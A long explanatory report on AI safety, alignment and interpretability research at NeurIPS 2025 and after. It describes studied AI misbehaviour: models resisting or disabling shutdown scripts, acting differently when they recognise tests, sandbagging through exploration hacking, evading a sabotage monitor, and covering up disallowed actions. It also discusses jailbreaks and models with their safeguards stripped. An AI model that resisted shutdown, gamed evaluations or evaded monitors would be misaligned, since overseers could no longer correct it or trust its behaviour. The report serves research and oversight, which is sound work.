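# AI safety, alignment and interpretability at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego and Mexico City

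## The conference in two cities and what its invited speakers said about AI

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is the largest academic conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It has met every year since 1987. The 39th meeting ran from 30 November to 7 December 2025, mostly in San Diego, with a small second site in Mexico City. *NeurIPS 2025 Retrospective* (Brunelle, 2025), a software developer's account of attending, gives demand for places and trouble with US visas as reasons for the second site.

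According to NeurIPS (2025), about 24,500 people attended in San Diego and 463 in Mexico City, and another 2,366 registered to follow online. These figures add up to 27,329, but NeurIPS gives a total of 26,382 and describes both that total and the San Diego figure as approximate. Either total is far higher than the 1,354 people the meeting drew in 2010.

Peer-reviewed papers are the core of the program, and in 2025 they came through three tracks. The main track takes research of every kind, the Datasets and Benchmarks track takes data and tests for AI systems, and the position paper track, new that year, takes papers that argue for a view. The chairs received 21,575 main-track submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Most authors present their work with a poster.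 The 2025 program also included tutorials, 63 workshops (one-day meetings on a single subject, which volunteers propose and run) and six hour-long invited talks.

### What "safety" means at such a meeting

People at NeurIPS use the word for very different work, and a few definitions help.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a misaligned coding agent asked to make a failing program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of repairing the program. Interpretability is the attempt to explain why a model produces its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation inside the neural network, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They might, for instance, try to find the components that make a chatbot refuse a request.

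Safety in the broad sense covers all work on making AI reliable, secure, understandable or aligned. A typical example from the NeurIPS program for 2 December is GRAID, a system that generates varied harmful messages so that developers can train a filter to catch them. Safety in the narrow sense is work aimed directly at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control. It includes, for example, an experiment on whether an AI agent will try to disable the software that monitors it.

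That same day also included a tutorial on human-AI alignment, with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among its presenters, and another on interpretability. The invited talks began the next morning. Only one of the six, given by a sociologist, was mainly about harm from AI.

### Tufekci on the wrong nightmares

Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, gave a talk on 3 December titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" Nearly 10,000 people attended, according to Princeton AI and Society Lab's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). Only attendees can watch the recording, as Ingram notes in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, but Tufekci published a long abstract and several listeners took notes.

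Tufekci thinks extinction caused by a superintelligence and, to a lesser degree, mass unemployment are the wrong nightmares. In her abstract on the NeurIPS website, she says doomers and optimists both assume the decisive moment will be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people in all areas, or of something beyond it. She expects trouble well before that, from what she calls "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", meaning systems that are passable, cheap, fast and everywhere.

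She argues from history that people who live through the early days of a technology compare it with the thing it replaces and miss what happens at scale. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to give it more Bibles and more indulgences to sell, but got the Reformation. Early motorists asked whether a car was faster than a horse and looked forward to streets without manure, but hardly anyone foresaw suburbs, smog or the geopolitics of oil. In an earlier lecture, reported in The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), she said cars won because "they were so much more easily available". She claims too much for the printing press, though. In her abstract, she credits it with religious wars that killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. The Thirty Years' War, the worst of them, began more than 160 years after Gutenberg's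 Bible and owed a good deal to dynastic rivalry.

She then called generative AI a "plausibility engine", a phrase that both Brunelle (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, and Yin, in *Invited talk*, wrote down. It produces text that looks right whether or not it is right, so it is most useful where something else can check the output, as in programming. Its errors also differ from a person's. Yin mentions letter-shift ciphers as an example. Someone who can decode a shift of thirteen places can also decode a shift of two, but language models have done much better with thirteen, which is common on the internet. Yin also records a stronger claim, that these models have no internal sense of correct and incorrect. That claim is open to dispute, but her argument needs only that the output takes little effort to produce and looks right.

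Tufekci says the harm comes from removing what she calls load-bearing friction, a difficulty that an institution has come to depend on. For example, writing a job application letter for one employer used to take an evening, so the letter was evidence that the applicant cared. Once a model can write a hundred of them in minutes, the letter no longer shows this. Tufekci expects employers to go back to relying on personal networks and famous universities, which would hurt applicants without connections even though applying has become easier.

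Effort is one of five kinds of proof that she thinks AI is breaking. Another is proof of authenticity, because courts and banks rely on voices and videos being hard to fake. Proof of accuracy is breaking because fluent, well-referenced prose no longer shows that its writer knows the subject. Proof of sincerity is breaking because a chatbot shows what she calls "all the human signals of sincerity" when it flatters and sympathises, and some vulnerable users believe it. The last is proof of humanity, by which she means the shared experience that gives art its value.

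She argues that two further steps, one commercial and one political, lead to her own doom scenario. First, AI companies need revenue and will get it as social media companies did, by holding people's attention and selling advertising, but this time the product talks and people trust it. She called this the big misalignment. The term fits because a chatbot tuned to keep its users talking may do exactly what its developer intends while working against the person using it. Second, when nobody can tell what is real, people will ask for cameras and identity checks. She made the same argument to a congress of radiologists that week, and Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, quotes her there as saying "my AI nightmare is less Terminator and more Big Brother". Her small-scale example was the classroom where students must now write their essays on camera.

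She doesn't think prohibition or nostalgia will work, so she asked the researchers in the hall to build ways of proving things that don't require watching everyone. She suggested cryptographic tools, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person show that a statement is true (that they are over eighteen, say) while revealing nothing else. Her precedent was public-key cryptography, which first let strangers communicate securely. She told the audience that they could do this work or take a great deal of money to make people scroll, and that they had a legacy to think about.

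In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, Boris the Brave, who had come partly to meet other AI safety researchers, thought Tufekci's talk plausible and well pitched. Ingram relays a report by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, in which a man in the audience objected that he and others already knew about the problems she raised. Tufekci replied that she mostly heard the field talk about mass unemployment and human extinction. Reisner suspected that both were right, and that developers work on the tangible problems while debating the imagined ones in public.

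Tufekci's talk is a weak argument against worrying about superhuman AI. A record of bad forecasts shows that people misjudge new technology, but not in which direction, and it also counts against her own forecast, as she admitted to the radiologists. Both dangers could also be real. Her own group, the Princeton AI and Society Lab, concedes in its *Executive Summary for AI and Society Lab at Princeton* that many risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", before naming the engagement business model as the urgent problem. Tufekci does make a strong case that serious harm can come before any breakthrough.

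### Sutton's agents that learn from experience

Richard Sutton, who spoke on the same stage that morning, sees superintelligence as the goal. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. He writes in his abstract that AI has become a huge industry and "to an extent it has lost its way".

Sutton objects that today's models largely stop learning once they are released. Training them further tends to overwrite what they already know, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* describes this problem as central to his case. He proposes a different design called Oak, for "options and knowledge". An Oak agent starts with no knowledge of any particular domain, and every part of it keeps learning while it runs. Each weight has its own learning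 rate, which the agent adjusts as it goes.

The agent also invents its own concepts, in a cycle of five steps. A household robot, for example, might first construct the feature "the door is open" and then set itself the subtask of making that true. Next it learns an option, Sutton's term for a way of behaving that achieves the subtask, and then a model of where that option leads and how much effort it takes. Finally, it uses such models to plan in actions like "open the door" instead of single motor commands, and it draws on these plans to construct new features.

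"I'm not going to share any results today," Sutton told the audience, according to Brunelle, and he granted that Oak has to wait until researchers have reliable methods for continual learning. He presented a research vision rather than a safety talk, but it rests on a view about safety. When he gave an earlier version in August 2025, he said that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world, as galtay summarised it. In his abstract, Sutton does not discuss how his design would affect testing. Developers now examine a model before they release it, but an agent that keeps learning and setting itself subtasks would soon differ from the one they examined.

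### Mitchell, Choi and Cho on what a result proves

Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked what anyone can conclude from a test score. Some researchers call language models "alien intelligences", and she proposed that AI researchers learn from the psychologists who study two other kinds, babies and animals. Her *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the cautionary example of Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controls and showed that Hans was reading the questioner's expressions. Hans failed whenever he could not see the questioner's face or the questioner did not know the answer.

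Mitchell wants controls of that sort for AI, and described two of her own. An earlier study had found GPT-3 about as good as people, or better, at analogies such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" She and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

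In the other study, her group used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. They asked three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, for the rule as well as the answer. When their grids were correct, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without capturing the idea behind the puzzle. However, the rule a person or model states may not be what produced the answer. These models are also old by now, so the percentages matter less than the method.

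Her talk was about cognition, and she did not present it as a safety talk, but the Clever Hans problem also affects tests of a model for dangerous abilities or good behaviour. *Thoughts on NeurIPS 2025* (2025), by an attendee who watched online, describes her talk and Tufekci's as warnings against treating the computer as a person.

Yejin Choi of Stanford, a co-author of one of the year's prize-winning papers, spoke about reasoning and where the field should put its effort. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of data, so she expects progress to come from smarter training, including on artificial data. Much of her talk concerned a dispute over whether reinforcement learning (RL) only sharpens abilities a model already has. After RL, a model gets more problems right at the first attempt but may solve fewer than before when given many attempts, which suggests that it does. Choi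 replied that the training in many of the papers was too brief or too careless to settle the question, or, as yongzx quotes her, "conclusions from effortless RL ≠ effortful RL". According to Yin's notes on Choi, *Invited Talk*, she ended by saying that AI should reflect the values of all humanity, that people everywhere should help to build it, and that it should serve everyone. These remarks concerned who controls AI, and only Tufekci's talk came closer to discussing governance.

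Kyunghyun Cho, of New York University and the biotechnology company Genentech, looked back on how he had chosen his research problems. His current idea is to have neural networks learn algorithms that people would otherwise design by hand. To estimate cause and effect, for example, he simulates many datasets in which the true effect is known and trains a network to estimate the effect from the data. On real data about a job-training scheme, the network matched the result of a randomised trial. A learned algorithm lacks the proof of what it will do that often comes with a classical one, so trust in it has to come from extensive testing, according to Yin's notes on Cho, *Invited talk*. This reliance on testing matters for safety in the broad sense and makes Mitchell's complaint about tests more pressing. Cho was modest about the results, and in his abstract for a later talk, Kempner Institute's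 *Lost in Problem Solving* (2026), he calls these studies "preliminary".

Andrew Saxe of University College London gave a mathematical account of how deep networks learn, in which pathways inside the network compete to fit the data first.

### Superhuman ability, or ordinary ability at scale

Neither Tufekci nor Sutton thinks that language models are on the way to becoming human minds. Sutton concludes that the field should build something else that will surpass people, and he looks forward to it. Tufekci concludes that asking whether machines will surpass people is a distraction, because a machine can wreck a hiring system or a court without being better than people at anything.

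Some later events support Tufekci's argument. By June 2026, when she gave the lecture again in London, lawyers had been filing briefs that cited case law made up by AI, an example given in the Fulbright Commission's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026). The briefs show the failure of accuracy she described, because they look like competent work. Her forecast about surveillance is harder to judge. Ingram writes that the US government seems set on using AI to watch its citizens, but Tufekci predicted that the public would ask for the cameras.

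Her evidence on jobs is thinner. She told the London audience that "AI is a useful toaster", good at predictable tasks and poor at messy ones like customer service. In a New York Times column, which NextDraft's *A Plausible Argument* quotes, she cites a chatbot that wrongly promised an Air Canada customer a refund and a McDonald's system that bungled orders. But the Air Canada ruling came in February 2024 and McDonald's dropped its trial that summer, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. Ingram mentions job cuts at the technology companies Block and Atlassian, which say they need fewer people, though some observers blame earlier over-hiring.

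Sutton has not changed his position either. In May 2026 he was still calling large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, The Tech (2026) reported. Those models have kept improving. That doesn't refute him, since his claim is about their eventual limits, but he is asking people to abandon a method that works for one that had no results to show in San Diego. Mitchell's position has held up better, partly because she is asking for evidence, not making a forecast. In August 2026 she was still arguing in Quanta Magazine that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and in *Academic Papers* she lists two new studies of the problem for NeurIPS 2026.

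None of the six invited speakers argues in their abstract that AI may become superhuman and that people may then lose control of it, which is the central fear behind safety in the narrow sense. Tufekci mentioned this fear but set it aside, and Sutton wants superhuman AI but does not share the fear. Boris the Brave found researchers who hold this view at the workshops and side events in San Diego.

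## The safety and interpretability workshops

The San Diego workshops took place on 6 and 7 December, after the main conference. Seven dealt with safety, broadly defined. Most of these concerned models that people misuse, alter or test badly, and few people came to discuss AI systems with their own goals.

The Lock-LLM workshop was about model theft and tampering. Anyone who can query a model can train a cheaper copy on its answers, which researchers call distillation, and anyone who has its weights can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. According to NeurIPS, the organisers wanted models that resist both, as well as unauthorised compression and editing. They also wanted watermarks that make misuse traceable. Such protections could also stop a hospital from adapting a model it had downloaded, so their effect depends largely on who decides what counts as unauthorised.

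The Reliable ML from Unreliable Data workshop covered missing, corrupted and manipulated data. Its organisers grouped jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training, with the older problem of users who learn to game an algorithm. Regulatable ML was about the gap between regulation and research. For instance, a regulator may require a bank to explain why its model refused a loan, and researchers must then work out what would count as an explanation.

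Two workshops were about what models can do and how they do it. Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle covered benchmarks and the abilities that emerge as language models grow. One of its organisers, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, studies models that notice when they are being tested, which makes their safety test scores hard to trust. CogInterp used theories and experiments from cognitive science, much as Mitchell had urged in her invited talk. Its organisers want to describe a model's thinking at a level between its test scores and its individual mechanisms. CogInterp ran at the same time as the Mechanistic Interpretability workshop.

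Mexico City had two more workshops. Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models covered the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems covered machines that can injure people.

No workshop title used "alignment" to refer to an AI system's goals. The closest was the Second Workshop on Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists, whose title refers to aligning two groups of researchers. Alignment of AI systems did come up within other workshops' programs. For example, a workshop on multi-turn interactions listed "loss of alignment" over a long conversation as a problem to discuss.

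FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, held an Alignment Workshop in San Diego on 1 and 2 December, outside the official program, and over 300 researchers came, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Speakers covered deception and sabotage by models, the monitoring of AI agents, jailbreaks, cybersecurity and governance. Much of this was safety in the narrow sense. For example, Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI Security Institute described an exercise in which one team had a strong model attempt sabotage while it wrote software, and another team had a weaker model monitor it. After three rounds, about 6% of attacks still got past a monitor that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless work.

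### Safeguards against biological misuse

Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI was the official workshop most closely concerned with catastrophe. The tentative schedule in NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists eight invited talks and six short paper presentations. Three of the talks dealt directly with how to keep AI from helping someone cause an outbreak.

Yoshua Bengio's safeguard depends on how developers build the AI. *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (Turner, 2026) lists his talk as "Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI: Scientist AI". Scientist AI is Bengio's research program for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. He had explained it in a keynote at the FAR.AI event a few days earlier. Ordinary training text mixes facts with people's claims, some of them false, and a model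 learns to imitate all of it. Bengio would rewrite the text so that verified facts and people's claims have different syntax. A model trained this way could learn that people make false claims without learning to repeat them as fact, and users could then trust its high-confidence statements.

Such a predictor could help with biosecurity by checking a more capable model's answers, estimating the chance that each would contribute to harm, and blocking those it was unsure about. Bengio claims that his method makes dangerous goals unlikely to arise by accident, but it would not stop someone from building a dangerous agent on purpose. Someone also still has to decide which facts count as verified.

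Peter Henderson of Princeton gave a talk, "The Bubble of Risk: Alignment & Safety Under Adaptation", on what happens to a model's safety after release. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and tests it thoroughly, someone else can weaken or remove those refusals with further training. Stephen Casper of MIT told the FAR.AI event that he had found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had explicitly removed the safeguards.

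*Deep Ignorance*, a paper at the biosecurity workshop, offers a partial remedy by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a later user to unlock. This suits models with downloadable weights, since the developer cannot run a filter on somebody else's computer. Casper said curating the data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering, though he did not think the available techniques would withstand sustained retraining.

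Russ Altman of Stanford gave a talk on "Mitigation and governance options for AI biosecurity". There is evidence that developers can do a lot themselves when they try. Xander Davies, also of the UK AI Security Institute, reported at the FAR.AI event that his team could still jailbreak every leading model, but that doing so for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so better safeguards on a company's own servers leave a large gap. Closing it means deciding who may release which weights, and that decision involves governments as well as engineers.

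Another paper at the workshop raised a problem for anyone making such decisions. In "exploration hacking", a model undergoing reinforcement learning avoids trying the answers that the training would reward. Testers use this kind of training to find out how much dangerous knowledge a model can apply. If the model can resist the training, a low score may mean only that the model held back.

### The mechanistic interpretability workshop

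Reading a model's internals, the subject of the Mechanistic Interpretability workshop on 7 December, is one possible way to tell whether the model is holding back. Over 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a successor. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) lists the keynote speakers as Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce.

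Olah told the story of Anthropic's interpretability work, and Kim summarized 15 years of the field in 15 minutes, according to the blog post *NeurIPS 2025* by an attendee who presented three papers there. One of those papers explains why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network. These attacks exploit interference between features in superposition, which overlap because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Another paper presents a benchmark for methods of generating fluent text that triggers a chosen feature inside a model.

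### DeepMind's case for practical methods

On 1 December, six days before the workshop, one of its organisers, Neel Nanda, publicly gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, and his team had hoped to recover from a network's weights a full account of what it computes, in terms a person can follow. The same goal had drawn many people into the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they now choose problems that matter for making AGI safe and judge a method by whether it helps to solve them.

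Their main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well because it recognised them. The researchers took the model's activations on a prompt saying it was in a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user. The difference is called a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the model seemed less aware of being tested and misbehaved about 8% of the time.

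A single pair of prompts was enough, even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will correspond to a concept a person can name. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk at the FAR.AI event, Nanda (2025) said in coarser words that the more ambitious work had been useless for this problem.

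His team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. They got the dictionary to reconstruct activations more accurately and with fewer items, but didn't learn whether the technique was useful. They learned more by testing it on practical tasks. They had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built on dictionary items would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows facts about a person or place. Simpler tools worked better for detecting or changing concepts that researchers could already name.

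Nanda and colleagues concluded from this that researchers should start with a goal that matters for future systems, then pick a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would be evidence of progress. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Nanda and colleagues advise trying the simplest methods first, and checking after about two weeks whether open-ended exploration has led to anything testable. They also warn that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie, would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

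Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled the shutdown script. To understand this apparent self-preservation, the team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. However, the team notes that the research group Palisade found some of OpenAI's Codex models still sometimes resisted after the same clarification.

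They call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and think the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good elsewhere, though they don't say that it is impossible or that everyone should stop. Their reasons for doubting it include superposition, the errors that remain in every dictionary, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one, making the experiment's results unclear.

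The steering example supports their view of methods better than their view of how to find them. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did that work, told them that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model. Nanda's team reply that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find by chance. That may be true, but their best success still came from fairly free exploration.

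### OpenAI's case for complete understanding

On 5 December Leo Gao, OpenAI's head of interpretability, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), writing for himself and not for his team. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the picture that builds up may be wrong. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. He expects the difference to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is behaving well or that it is scheming.

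Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until the problem goes away can't tell which later change will bring it back. Gao thinks many practical approaches will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

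Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the real activations with those the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit, the set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour, by disabling everything outside it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to the stricter ones. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

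Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the circuit left out a large part of the network. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

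The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao says, because his group trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. Nearly all of their weights are zero, so each part connects to few others. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He hopes studying it would show how to do the same for GPT-2, but concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

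### Where they disagree

Nanda and Gao both want experiments that could prove them wrong, and neither wants the other's work to end, but they disagree about what should count as success. Nanda's team want a result that would impress someone with no interest in interpretability, such as finding a goal planted in a model, and they would judge ambitious work by the same standard. Gao accepts evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network, even if nobody can use the explanation yet.

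Nanda's team think networks contain some clear structure that drives most behaviour and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matters. If so, a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, took this view in *At AI's biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery* (NBC News, 2025): "I suspect deep-learning models don't have a simple explanation". Similarly, a commenter on Gao's post objected that a person could look up only the details needed for a particular question, but couldn't be certain of the answer without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changed it. The commenter argued that this would require understanding everything.

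Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that practical methods are limited. If developers find an internal signal of bad behaviour and train the model until the signal disappears, they may only teach the model to hide the behaviour. Deeper understanding would let them find the cause. The steering result lends this argument some support. Nanda and colleagues admit that the vector Anthropic removed could have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. They don't believe this happened, but ruling it out requires the kind of knowledge Gao wants.

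Even so, DeepMind's team made the stronger case about what most researchers should do next. A safety test on a leading model had failed, and the team could show that a simple method had partly repaired the test. Gao's evidence was clean explanations of small models built for the purpose. His case depended on how far that work would scale, which was still unknown.

Martian, an AI company, offered $1 million in prizes for progress on complaints from both camps. In *Martian Interpretability Challenge*, the company says that current work often finds correlations instead of causes and explains narrow cases in ways that don't generalise, as Gao might also argue. It adds that the work is of little use to engineers and does not scale to the largest models, which is closer to Nanda's view. Martian focused on models that write code because anyone can run the code to test an explanation of it.

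### A year later

The argument became the theme of the next workshop. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a program for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to encourage debate between supporters of the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

Some of the new work fits neither label well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.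 The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic moved towards DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but had shifted over the past year to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The need had become pressing because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also thinks that improving and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly has become more urgent.

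Anthropic's change is more significant than DeepMind's, since Olah's team had done as much as anyone to make complete understanding the field's goal. But the change doesn't show whether Gao's goal is possible, because a team that needs answers within 18 months would put that goal aside even if it were achievable in ten years.

DeepMind's 2025 advice to read a model's written reasoning has also become dated. Nanda's team praised the method as easy and surprisingly powerful, and used it to solve the shutdown puzzle. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The method is already weakening, in line with Gao's prediction that practical methods would break.

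## The safety papers and the awards

None of the seven papers that won awards at NeurIPS 2025 was about safety in the narrow sense. Four were named best papers and three were runners-up. The program chairs and the chairs of the Datasets and Benchmarks track nominated a 14-member committee, drawn mostly from universities. The committee had to pick "a handful of highly impactful papers" from that track and the main track (NeurIPS, 2025), so position papers could not win.

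Three of the seven award-winning papers relate to safety, broadly defined. The other four cover a change to the attention mechanism in language models, reinforcement learning with networks of up to 1,024 layers, why image generators do not simply memorise their training data, and a 30-year-old problem in learning theory. The conference also gave its first Sejnowski-Hinton Prize to a 2016 paper on "feedback alignment", a theory of how brains might learn that is unrelated to AI alignment (NeurIPS, *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize*, 2025).

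### Do language models all give the same answers?

The best paper from the Datasets and Benchmarks track, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), studied how similar language models' answers are. It started from 37,426 short English messages that people had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o, a newer model, classed 26,070 of them as open-ended, meaning that many different answers would be good, as with a request for a poem about a sunset. When people checked a sample of 100, a majority agreed that 89 were open-ended.

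The team then had more than 70 models answer 100 of these queries 50 times each, at settings that encourage variety. They compared answers using a sentence embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. When one model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

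Answers from different models were nearly as close to each other, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the 1,250 answers formed just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

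The paper's 31,250 human judgements are matters of taste. For each of 50 queries, 25 people rated 15 answers and compared 10 pairs of answers, and they often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues compared these judgements with scores from reward models and AI judges. Reward models learn to predict what people prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. AI judges are chatbots that grade answers. Scores from both matched the average human rating less well when the answers were about equally good or when the 25 people disagreed.

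Jiang and colleagues blame training data in which one answer is clearly better and only a few people rated each item. A reward model trained on such data scores quality on a single scale. If it scores one of two equally good poems higher, the chatbot learns to write that kind of poem. The explanation is plausible, but part of the drop would occur with any judge, because when answers barely differ in quality, chance accounts for more of the difference between their ratings and correlations fall.

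Jiang and colleagues call the sameness a long-term AI safety risk, because people who keep reading uniform answers may come to think alike. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the evidence for the sameness in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared it to a river and only 3.3% to weaving, so there was one dominant idea and various rare ones. This corrects the original description, but the worry largely remains, because nine in ten answers used the same image.

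Their objection to the baseline is more serious. Two answers to the same query share a topic and a tone, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original paper's pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

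Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply be imitating humans well. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Jiang and colleagues had tried one sampling method meant to increase variety, found that it helped little, and concluded that developers must change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute this conclusion. They reworded the request instead. Telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, for instance, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so this is a partial remedy at best. Newer models had not solved the problem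 either, since their average similarity under the ordinary request was still about 0.8.

The claim about long-term safety is therefore unproven. The experiments measured what models write, not how it affects readers. Any harm would be to culture, which is very different from losing control of AI. One possible link to safety in the narrow sense is that developers often use one model to check another, and similar models might miss the same errors, although using the same metaphors is weak evidence that they do.

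### Does reinforcement learning teach a model anything new?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to train reasoning models. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests on code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that passed. Many researchers believed that models could discover new ways of reasoning through this training, much as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies.

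In the runner-up paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this belief with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose the base model, before RLVR, solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The average scores are then:

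| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
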